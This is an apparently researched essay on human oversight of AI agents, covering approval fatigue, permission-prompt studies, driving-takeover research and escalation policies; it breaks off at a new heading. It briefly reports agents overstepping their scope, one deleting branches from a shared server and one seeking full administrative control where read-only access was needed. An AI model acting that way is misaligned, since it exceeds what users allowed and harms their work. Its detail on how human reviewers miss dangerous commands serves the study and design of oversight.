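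In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge thought that watching for faults, one of the tasks automation leaves to people, was beyond them. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention to a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Having them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

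Two of her observations apply to fleets. She suspected that the automated systems of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. She also wrote that the most successful systems, which rarely need help, may require the most spending on training. Waymo has said that its cars ask for help less often per mile than they used to. If it shrinks its staff to match, each assistant may still answer as many requests as before, but those requests would probably be harder.

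Bainbridge's paper includes few measurements of how fast skills fade, but more recent evidence supports part of its argument. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This is worrying for supervisors of agents because they mostly contribute judgment.

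Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI aid for colonoscopy. Doctors working without the aid found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of examinations before it was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use the aid, and a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and add that people who learn a job alongside an agent may never acquire the skills needed to oversee it. Evidence from coding agents is still indirect. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced Python programmers fixed 57 percent of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and beginners 17 percent, although only seven participants were advanced and six were beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.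 So catching defects seems to depend on programming skill, which delegation might erode and time spent supervising agents may not replace.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Permission prompts combine several of these problems, because a busy person has to judge a long series of mostly harmless commands. Anthropic tested how well people do this in a study published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

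The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands that reached them, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it allowed.

Judging by those figures, a human behind the check would add little. The check let 116 commands through, and the testers stopped 6 of them, or about 5 percent, compared with nearly 15 percent of the commands that the check also blocked. People and software therefore tended to miss the same commands, and together they would have stopped 89.6 percent, barely more than the software alone. A person behind the check would see far fewer prompts and might read them more carefully, but the experiment did not test that arrangement.

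The evidence for approval fatigue is that testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, however, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who reached 50 prompts before the dangerous command appeared may have been quicker or less careful from the start. More importantly, testers were already letting about 83 percent of dangerous commands through early on, when they had had little time to tire. Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains only a small part of the failure. The rarity of danger and the low stakes are at least as plausible explanations.

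The most obvious objection to the study is that the stakes were low. The testers were not working on their own code, and a deleted folder would not have hurt them. C in the formula above was therefore small for them, so we would expect a low catch rate even from perceptive people. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, in an article that announced it as the new default. A count such as 143 out of 1,053 leaves little room for interpretation, but the company chose the commands, the setting and what to publish. The article doesn't report how often testers or the automated check refused safe commands in this experiment, so the comparison is incomplete. The software developer Simon Willison, commenting the day after publication, accepted that confirming every action doesn't keep people safe, but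 pointed out that the check still missed 11 percent. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

No outside group seems to have repeated the experiment. Anthropic's supporting evidence comes from real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model graded these sessions for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. It found harm as serious as damage to a production system in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The objection about stakes doesn't apply here, because these were real projects. But users chose their own mode, so people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

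### What approval rates can show

Anthropic takes the 97 percent approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though careful reviewers would also approve most requests. The company's comparison with plans is more informative because it shows that users are willing to say no. They reject 39 percent of the plans that agents present before starting work. But people have far more reasons to reject a plan than a command, since a plan can be safe and still be the wrong approach. The gap between 3 and 39 percent would exist even if people read both with equal care.

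Changes to settings are harder to explain away. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain shell commands run without approval, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. 62 percent had used the mode that bypasses permission requests or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading such behaviour as growing trust, because repeated approval may equally reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

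People may cause more damage by switching off approval prompts than by misreading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information (some cases involved both). For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The reports cover only cases of harm, so they can't show how often automatic approval is harmless.

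Developers also say they are inattentive on their own projects. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64 percent said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61 percent among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code. People who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than people who did not (70 percent compared with 43), even after controlling for how much each person used agents. So higher stakes may not raise the catch rate as much as the objection to Anthropic's study suggests, though a survey can't measure the catch rate.

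### Reviewers who did better

Several smaller experiments found higher catch rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching actions and allowed 94 percent of the necessary ones. The overreaching action they allowed most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people approved and many would consider helpful. Without that action, they blocked 68 percent.

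In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Participants stopped 45 percent of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, and 76 percent with a display that also showed the user's original instructions, the history of the work and the consequence of the action. With the fuller display, they took 33 seconds over each decision instead of 16, and approved 86 percent of the safe requests instead of 92 percent.

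| Study | Reviewers | Share of cases that were bad | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers | one prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, first round | 36 programmers | one hidden defect in three tasks | 28% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, second round | the same | the same | 51% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 in 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 non-developers | 7 in 18 | 60% |
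| Hossain and colleagues, fullest display | 20 volunteers | 6 in 12 | 76% |

The lowest figure comes from the study in which danger was rarest, even though Anthropic's command was clearly dangerous and the problems in the other studies were often subtle. This fits the research on rare targets but doesn't prove that rarity lowered the figure, because the studies also differ in their tasks, their reviewers and what counts as a catch. A cleaner test would give similar people the same prompts and vary only the share that are dangerous. Until then, the higher figures are a poor guide to everyday supervision, where far fewer than half of requests are dangerous.

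Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues improved from 28 to 51 percent after seeing how their first solutions turned out, though practice may also have helped. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. They usually did not realize they had missed it, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of those cases. Typing and mouse movement were also poor signs of success, since participants who fixed a defect spent more of their time without touching the keyboard, perhaps because they were reading.

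Yan's experiment also casts doubt on the idea that people will read requests more carefully if they receive fewer of them. In one group, a model let 8 of the 18 actions through and sent the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went too far. These participants approved 46 percent of those 7, while people who judged all 18 actions approved 40 percent. The session took only about 11 minutes, so neither group had much time to grow tired, and a difference might still appear over a working day.

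## How well people take over at short notice

Even a rested supervisor who is willing to refuse a request starts each takeover without knowing what the agent has been doing. Most of the evidence on how people handle this comes from cars that drive themselves on motorways and alert the driver to take over when they reach a situation they can't handle. Researchers have timed thousands of these takeovers, nearly all in simulators, and the results depend heavily on when they consider a takeover complete.

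### The steps of a takeover

The driver has to notice the request, leave the other task, look at the road, understand the situation, decide what to do, and act. The takeover isn't complete until the steering settles, and the car may wander in its lane before then. Some of these steps overlap. *What determines the take-over time?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2015) describes a process in which the hands and feet return to the controls while the driver is still making sense of the scene. A driver can therefore be physically ready well before being mentally ready.

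Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed several of the steps in taking over separately. They tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator, and had some of them play Tetris on a tablet until a red symbol and a warning sound signalled that they should take over. The table shows how long it took for 90 percent of the Tetris players to reach each step.

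| Step | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 s |
| First look at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s |

Some drivers had switched the automation off before they first looked in a mirror. At 120 km/h, a car covers 400 to 500 metres in 12 to 15 seconds. Mirror checks can also overstate how much drivers understood, since people can look without taking much in.

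The late glances didn't lead to more accidents in this experiment. Collisions and critical situations were about as common among people who had driven by hand throughout, and the distracted drivers braked just as promptly for a hazard after the request. They also drove a little more slowly, perhaps because they knew they had missed something. The car helped them by keeping its lane and its distance until they took over. If nobody took over within 10 seconds, the car stopped, which was sometimes necessary.

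### How quickly drivers respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was measured from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds over 520 sets of conditions. The averages for individual sets ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

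To find out what makes people faster or slower, they also compared conditions within the same study.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available instead of less | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Other traffic on the road (few studies) | +0.49 s |
| Watching or reading something without holding it | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request (few studies) | −0.54 s |
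| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Warning by sound instead of only on a display (few studies) | −1.41 s |

The first row shows why takeover time is an awkward measure of ability. Drivers who have more time take longer because they check their mirrors and adjust their seat first, so a fast response may only mean that the driver was in trouble. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how fast people can take over and how fast they see a reason to, and suspect that this difference is why they found no clear effect of age.

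The effect of repetition suggests that 2.72 seconds is too short an estimate for a rare handoff. Most of the studies put each person through several conditions, so many of the measured takeovers were not the person's first. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded.

Takeovers without time pressure are slower and vary more. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take back control in non-urgent situations while they were either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system. The typical driver took about four and a half seconds when monitoring and six when reading. The slowest took 25.7 seconds and the fastest 1.9. In its announcement of the results, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the University of Southampton advises designers to look at this range and not just the average.

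Even when the average takeover time is short, some takeovers can be much slower. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a median of 2.5 seconds and one takeover in ten lasting longer than 5 seconds. The average is then 2.9 seconds, close to the figure from the 129 studies, but about one takeover in 35 lasts more than 7 seconds and about one in 190 more than 10. If a fleet produced 10,000 such handoffs a day and each allowed 10 seconds, about 50 of them would get no response in time.

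Takeover times can also differ substantially between simulators and real cars, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026). The review mentions 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which took 1.14 seconds on average. These drivers were probably watching the road as part of their job, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a newspaper would take over.

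Some real cars give far less notice than the experiments do. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, published in September 2025, reports track tests of two cars in situations their lane-keeping could not handle. On average, one car requested a takeover 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Almost nobody can respond that fast, so a driver who prevents the accident must already have been watching, and the request itself helps very little.

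### Acting before understanding

Zeeb and colleagues staged an emergency in which drivers had to respond almost at once. In their simulator, 89 people wrote texts and searched the internet on the car's central display while the car drove itself. After two easy takeovers with 12 seconds' notice, the vehicle ahead swerved at the last moment and revealed a broken-down car. The participants had 4.9 to 6.6 seconds before they would hit it. A convoy was passing in the next lane, so the only safe response was to brake.

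The researchers grouped the drivers by where they had looked during the minute before. The longest spell without looking at the road averaged 44 seconds in the most absorbed group and 9 seconds in the most watchful. The groups did not differ in how soon they touched the steering wheel, which took 1.14 seconds on average. But the most absorbed drivers began to brake later than the most watchful (after 2.3 seconds, compared with 1.6) and crashed more often (45.0 percent, compared with 15.2 percent).

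All but two of the drivers who crashed hit a car in the next lane. They had presumably steered around the obstacle without checking that lane, and getting their hands to the wheel sooner would not have helped. The percentages represent 9 crashes among 20 drivers in one group and 5 among 33 in the other. The drivers also chose how often to look up, so the absorbed ones may have been less careful people.

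Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated videos, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane motorway. After each video, participants placed the surrounding cars on a map and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own. Their placement of the cars stopped improving at video lengths of around 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. People quickly perceive where other cars are, but need longer to judge the speeds they would use to predict where those cars will be.

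This task may exaggerate the time people need, since a driver doesn't have to draw the scene from memory. But drivers also took several seconds to catch up in a test closer to real driving. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compares drivers who took over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a possible hazard with others who had been driving all along. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers who took over needed at least 8 seconds to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as the others.

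Steering takes even longer to settle. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed how 37 experienced drivers took over in a moving simulator. On one drive the automation switched off every six minutes, and on another whenever the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. In both cases, drivers made few steering corrections for the first 10 seconds, then a burst of them, and became steady only after 35 to 40 seconds, in which a car at motorway speed travels more than a kilometre.

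Drivers steered better after the regular handoffs, and Merat and colleagues attribute this to drivers expecting them. The design can't quite show this, because the irregular handoffs came when the driver was looking elsewhere, so they were both less predictable and worse timed. By the third irregular handoff, about half the drivers had learned to keep their eyes on the road so that the automation stayed on. This is useful for a car company, but it defeats the purpose of automation meant to let people do something else.

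*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) examined speed and quality separately in 466 takeovers by 57 drivers. The drivers did a memory task of varying difficulty and then had 7 seconds to avoid a collision in light, medium or no traffic. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, but the quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, meaning how far a driver's ability exceeded the demands of the moment.

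The finding is plausible, because someone who understands the scene can still handle it badly if it is too demanding. But part of the evidence on awareness and capacity came from questionnaires that drivers filled in after each takeover, so a driver who had just made a clean lane change may have remembered having plenty of capacity.

Researchers often give distracted drivers 7 seconds' notice to take over from an automated car. In their 2026 review, Liang, Calvert and van Lint describe this as too short for many people, and find studies recommending 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies that reported both the recommended notice and the time drivers took to take over, the notice was on average 6 seconds longer. They also warn against very early requests, because a driver who sees no danger may think the request is a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long a particular driver will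 need in the current situation, and add a margin. That would suit a varied group of people better than a fixed notice, but the car would have to predict slow takeovers correctly, and those are the hardest to predict.

### Air France 447

Extra seconds don't help much if the person can't make sense of what they see. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections. The captain had left the cockpit a few minutes earlier to rest. According to the final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigators, the co-pilot at the controls announced almost immediately that he had taken control, which is fast by the usual measure of takeover time.

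He then pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, and couldn't work out the situation either. Valid speed readings had returned within about a minute, but by then the crew no longer knew which instruments to believe. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the handoff, and all 228 people on board died.

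The stall warning added to the confusion. It sounded continuously for almost a minute, then stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer rejected the data the warning relied on. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again. Pulling back made it stop. A crew member judging these actions by the aircraft's reactions would have concluded that pulling back was right and lowering the nose was wrong.

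The BEA studied thirteen other flights on which similar aircraft lost reliable speed readings in cruise, and those crews kept control. It found that the co-pilots on the accident flight had not been trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude. The accident therefore doesn't show that people generally fail at such handoffs, but it does show that when an automated system disengages because its information is contradictory, a person has to resolve the contradiction with less time and often less recent practice.

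### Entering a scene from outside

Unlike the driver and the pilots, who were in the vehicle, a robotaxi's remote assistant joins through a screen, hasn't followed the journey and can't feel the car move. The video experiment by Lu and colleagues is probably a better guide to this job than to driving, because its participants also looked at an unfamiliar scene on a monitor. If its results carry over, an assistant needs about ten seconds to know where everything is and longer to judge how fast everything is moving.

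Whether that matters depends on what the person has to decide. They can tell from the road layout whether a lane is closed, but to decide whether the car can pull out before a bus, they have to judge the bus's speed, and they may not do that well within a few seconds. The car's software measures that speed continuously, so it makes sense to leave such decisions to the software and ask the person about things like the meaning of traffic cones.

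Direct studies of remote operators are few and small. Clare Mutzenich and colleagues (2021) showed ten people eight videos of driving scenes, stopped each one, and asked them to describe what they saw, what was happening and what would happen next. The participants mixed the three together instead of going through them in order, and used guesses about what would happen to explain what they were seeing. The steps of a takeover may therefore be less orderly than the models describe, but the study wasn't designed to measure how long people take to understand a scene or whether a decision based on that understanding would have been safe.

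Robotaxi companies could answer both questions from their own records. They know when each request arrived, when the assistant opened it and what the assistant replied. They could also ask a second assistant to judge the same case without time pressure. The share of answers that differ would show how much hurrying worsens the answers. Nothing of this kind seems to be public.

### Returning to interrupted work

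Someone supervising coding agents usually has work of their own, and each handoff interrupts it. They also have to pick up the agent's work again after a gap. To measure how quickly people resume a task, psychologists use the resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the first action on the original task.

Christopher Monk, Gregory Trafton and Deborah Boehm-Davis (2008) interrupted people during a task with several nested steps. People took longer to resume after longer interruptions and after more demanding ones, which fits the theory that the memory of a goal fades unless a person rehearses it. The interruptions lasted at most about a minute, and the measured delays lasted seconds.

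Programming seems to involve longer delays. Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber (2011) analysed 10,000 recorded sessions by 86 programmers. After an interruption, programmers typically took 10 to 15 minutes to start editing code again. When they were interrupted while editing a piece of code, they resumed editing it within a minute only 10 percent of the time. Many looked at several places in the code before changing anything. The recordings come from ordinary work, so some of the delay may have been email or coffee, and some was reading the programmer would have done anyway.

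These programmers were returning to code they had written themselves. A supervisor who takes over from an agent may have to learn what the programmers only had to remember, so the figures may be too low for supervising agents. But they could also be too high, because an agent can supply a summary, which a programmer's own half-finished code does not.

### What carries over to AI agents

A coding agent can usually pause before running a command, so the seven-second deadlines of driving matter little for its supervisor. The driving research is more useful for showing that people can respond before they understand the situation. A developer can click "approve" as fast as a driver can grab the wheel, and neither action shows how much the person understands. Some direct evidence of this among developers comes from the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues, who worked faster on the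 tasks where they missed the hidden defect.

Giving people more time to respond wouldn't necessarily make them more careful. Drivers use extra time to look around because they are inside the car. A developer who wants to get back to her own work has a reason to answer quickly even if the agent can wait. People decided better, and more slowly, with the fuller display tested by Hossain and colleagues, but the study can't separate the effect of the extra time from that of the extra information.

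A developer taking over from an agent also has far more to reconstruct than a driver does. A driver can see most of what they need through the windscreen. A developer needs to know which approaches the agent tried, which files it changed and what it assumed, and the current code shows only part of this. Even the messages behind the trivia answer that Passi and Singh describe would take about half an hour to read. A night of coding may produce far more, so most supervisors will rely on a briefing, and the agent that made the mistake may have written it.

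Having to work out what an agent has been doing also reduces fan-out, the number of agents one person can handle. Suppose an agent works alone for an hour and then needs a decision that takes 5 minutes. The basic formula gives 60/5 + 1 = 13 agents. If the developer first needs 10 minutes to catch up, interaction time is 15 minutes and fan-out falls to 60/15 + 1 = 5. The 10-minute figure is an analogy from Parnin and Rugaber's study of programmers, and a good briefing might cut it to two minutes.

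Other lessons from driving are weaker. Drivers seem to handle expected handoffs better, which suggests that developers would do better with planned review points than with random interruptions. Nobody appears to have tested this with coding agents, and a planned review can come after the damage is done. Repetition, which helps drivers, may even make people worse at overseeing agents. A driver who takes over a second faster the next time has probably learned something useful, but someone who approves commands faster may be showing approval fatigue, so an employer who rewards quick responses could be rewarding careless approvals.

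No published experiment seems to have measured how long a person takes to understand an AI agent's work after hours away from it. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could stop coding agents after 10 minutes, one hour or four hours, some of which had gone wrong, and hand each to either the developer who started it or a colleague who had never seen it. They would record when the person first acted, when they could correctly explain the state of the work, and whether their decision was right. If developers still acted quickly after longer runs but took longer to understand the work, they would have the same problem as the drivers who touched the wheel in 1.14 seconds and then steered into the convoy.

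## Which decisions should go to a human

Every handoff takes some of a supervisor's attention, and the supervisor may still answer wrongly. An escalation policy should therefore escalate only the actions for which a human's answer is worth the attention it takes. The policy can allow, escalate or block each action, and the best choice depends on how risky the action is and how well the human recognises danger.

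### The cost of allowing, escalating and blocking

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, and L the loss if a harmful action goes ahead. A human review costs c, and blocking a safe action costs B. The human's catch rate, d, is the share of harmful actions she stops among those she reviews. The expected costs are then:

*allow: pL*

*escalate: c + p(1 − d)L*

*block: (1 − p)B*

Escalating has a lower expected loss than allowing when p is above c/(dL), and a lower expected loss than blocking when p is below (B − c)/(B + (1 − d)L). These formulas assume the human never refuses a safe action.

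Suppose L is 50, c is 1 and B is 10. If the reviewer catches 80 percent of harmful actions, escalation is best for actions with a 2.5 to 45 percent chance of being harmful. Less risky actions aren't worth a review, and riskier ones are better blocked because she would miss one harmful action in five. If she catches only 13.6 percent, like the testers in Anthropic's study, escalation is best only between about 14.7 and 16.9 percent. If she catches less than 12 percent, escalation is never best, and the policy should allow or block every action without asking her.

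Real reviewers also refuse some share f of safe actions, so escalation loses a further (1 − p)fB. The next table uses the same L, c and B, with results from the reviewer experiments described earlier.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions stopped | Safe actions refused | Escalation is best when p is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer (invented) | 80% | 0% | 2.5% and 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest display | 76% | 14% | 6.1% and 37% |
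| Yan, approving every action | 60% | 6% | 5.3% and 28% |
| The 1,053 testers | 13.6% | 0% (assumed) | 14.7% and 16.9% |
| The 1,053 testers | 13.6% | 2% (assumed) | never |

The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If L rises from 50 to 1,000, the careful reviewer should see actions with a 0.125 to 4.3 percent chance of being harmful. The policy should block actions with a higher chance, because a reviewer who misses one danger in five is no longer good enough. So some actions are too dangerous to leave to a quick human approval. By default, Anthropic treats sending code or secrets outside the user's environment this way. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode should never approve it, and a user who wants to do it must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

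The burden of blocking an action varies just as much, from a minute's delay for a coding agent to a traffic jam behind a robotaxi that will not drive past cones. When blocking a safe action is less of a burden than reviewing it, escalation is never the best choice, however good the reviewer is.

### Learning to defer

The rule gives the human one catch rate for every kind of action, but people are better at some cases than others. Machine-learning researchers have studied how software can account for this. The simplest method is selective classification, in which a model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a 1970 paper. Selective classification ignores whether the person would do any better. In learning to defer, the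 software also estimates the person's chance of being right and gives the case to whoever is more likely to decide correctly.

Choosing cases by how much human review would help, rather than by the software's confidence alone, matters most when the reviewer has little time. Suppose she can review only one of two cases. In the first, the software has a 60 percent chance of being right and she has a 90 percent chance. In the second, the chances are 50 and 70 percent. Selective classification would send her the second case because the software's confidence is lower. But her review raises the chance of a correct decision by 30 percentage points in the first case and only 20 in the second, so she should get the first.

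Alves and colleagues built a system, DeCCaF, that makes this kind of choice for a whole team. One model estimates the chance that the software is right about a case, and another estimates the same for each reviewer. A solver then assigns cases in batches, keeping the expected cost of errors low without exceeding anyone's capacity. The second model needs only one past human decision per case, which is what a company's records usually contain. In tests on simulated bank account applications with nine simulated fraud analysts, the system reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average.

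The analysts and the software each had to take about a tenth of the cases, so the test measures how well DeCCaF matches cases to reviewers, not how many cases people should see. Alves and colleagues also warn against training the software only on the cases it will keep. Software trained that way would be worst at the cases it normally defers, and would have to decide them itself whenever the humans were away, which is also a risk for an agent that runs overnight.

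DeCCaF limits each person's workload but treats her accuracy as constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its system, FALCON, counts the cases a person has already reviewed and models her accuracy as rising during a short warm-up, then falling along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. Because each deferral after that warm-up makes later ones less reliable, FALCON learns to defer the cases where her review helps most.

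FALCON was more accurate than four other methods on all four sets of images, with accuracy averaged over every possible split of the work between software and human. In the hardest comparison, where simulated reviewers tired quickly, FALCON scored 72.4 percent and the next-best method 67.4. When reviewers stayed accurate, it led by less than a point. It also came first when the simulated reviewers tired at a rate taken from real radiologists, whose recall fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 consecutive mammogram readings.

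The reviewers in these tests were simulated, however, and their chance of error depended only on how many cases they had seen, not on how difficult the images were. People often struggle with the same cases as the software, as Anthropic's testers did, and deferring those cases to them helps less. FALCON also treats every review as equally tiring and allows no recovery during a session.

### When more escalation lets more danger through

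Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies these ideas to coding agents. He labelled 125 proposed actions himself, judging 42 safe to run, 52 in need of approval and 31 to be blocked. He deliberately included many difficult cases, such as installing an unfamiliar software package. He then had a language model play a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

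Much of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Better detection of danger won't settle that disagreement. An employer has to decide how much risk its agents may take and train its reviewers to apply that standard. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the simulated ones did.

An automated guard, also partly a language model, gave each action a risk score and escalated those above a threshold. To catch every dangerous action in this set, it had to escalate nearly all the safe ones too. Turan then simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes until the number of requests exceeds her capacity. Each request beyond that lowers her reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 percent.

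| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangers let through at that rate | Dangers let through at full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating every action let through more of the dangerous actions than escalating 64 percent, because the reviewer was already tired when many of them reached her. This follows directly from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. He describes it as a modelling result and calls for a study with real people.

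The 64 percent is not a target for other systems, because two-thirds of Turan's actions needed approval or blocking, whereas most of what a real agent does is harmless. Turan also had one reviewer handle every request without a break. Suppose two people with a capacity of 25 each took half of the actions, and the dangerous ones were evenly spread. By the same formula, about 23 percent of the dangerous actions would get through at full escalation, compared with 42 percent for one person at the best escalation rate. If the fatigue curve is anything like this steep, adding a second reviewer or a break helps more than adjusting the threshold.

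Fatigue also raises c, the cost of a review, above the minute or so that the review takes. In Turan's model, once the reviewer is past her capacity, each extra request lowers her reliability on later ones by two percentage points until it reaches the minimum. If ten dangerous requests remain and each would cause a loss of 50, one extra request adds 10 to the expected loss, compared with a direct review cost of 1.

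### Triggers for escalation

Companies that describe their escalation policies use simpler triggers than these calculations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if it would cost more than a set limit. The rule is easy to apply, but it checks probability and loss separately. Suppose the threshold is 90 percent, and an action within the spending limit has an 8 percent chance of going wrong in a way that would take a lot of work to undo. Under the rule, the agent would go ahead without escalating. If the repair would cost 50, allowing the action has an expected cost of 4, while showing it to the careful reviewer has an expected cost of 1.8.

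Irreversibility is a good trigger because a mistake that can't be undone usually causes a large loss, and few actions are irreversible. According to Digital Watch, Anthropic found that irreversible actions, such as messages to people outside the organisation, made up only a tiny fraction of what agents did. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about satisfied customers, describes an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health who configured the automated check not to approve emails and chat messages. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto goes back to verifying each step by hand when an agent works on production systems.

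Whether an action is irreversible can depend on circumstances that a list of commands doesn't capture. A command that resets a code repository is harmless if everyone has saved their work, but otherwise it can destroy a day's changes. Anthropic's check now inspects the repository's state before evaluating such a command.

Scope is harder to judge because it depends on what the user meant. In one incident Anthropic records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent started deleting branches (separate lines of work) from the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, an agent that needed read-only access to billing data tried to obtain full administrative control. Anyone who compared the request with the action would notice the mismatch in the billing case, but even a careful reviewer would struggle to spot it in the branch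 case.

An agent that escalates when it is uncertain has to know how likely it is to be right. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested this with eight language models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. They assume that the human is always right, so a model should act only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − c/L, where c is the penalty for escalating and L is the penalty for a wrong action. If L is four times c, the threshold is 75 percent.

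The researchers first gave the models no costs and estimated the prediction accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for GPT-5-nano, which belong to the same family. Models overestimated their own accuracy in 66 percent of the comparisons. These models are older and mostly smaller than the best now available, but the variation means that a company that replaces the model inside its agent may change how often the agent escalates, even if its policy stays the same.

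When GPT-5-mini was told the costs and allowed to reason for longer, it chose correctly between acting and escalating 87 percent of the time, up from 65 percent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained one model to calculate the expected costs explicitly, and it was right almost every time, even on a kind of decision it had not seen in training. But its instructions included an estimate of how accurate the prediction was likely to be, so it only had to do the arithmetic. Without that estimate, it was right about 84 percent of the time. A coding agent in the middle of a task usually gets no such estimate.

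### How often agents stop to ask

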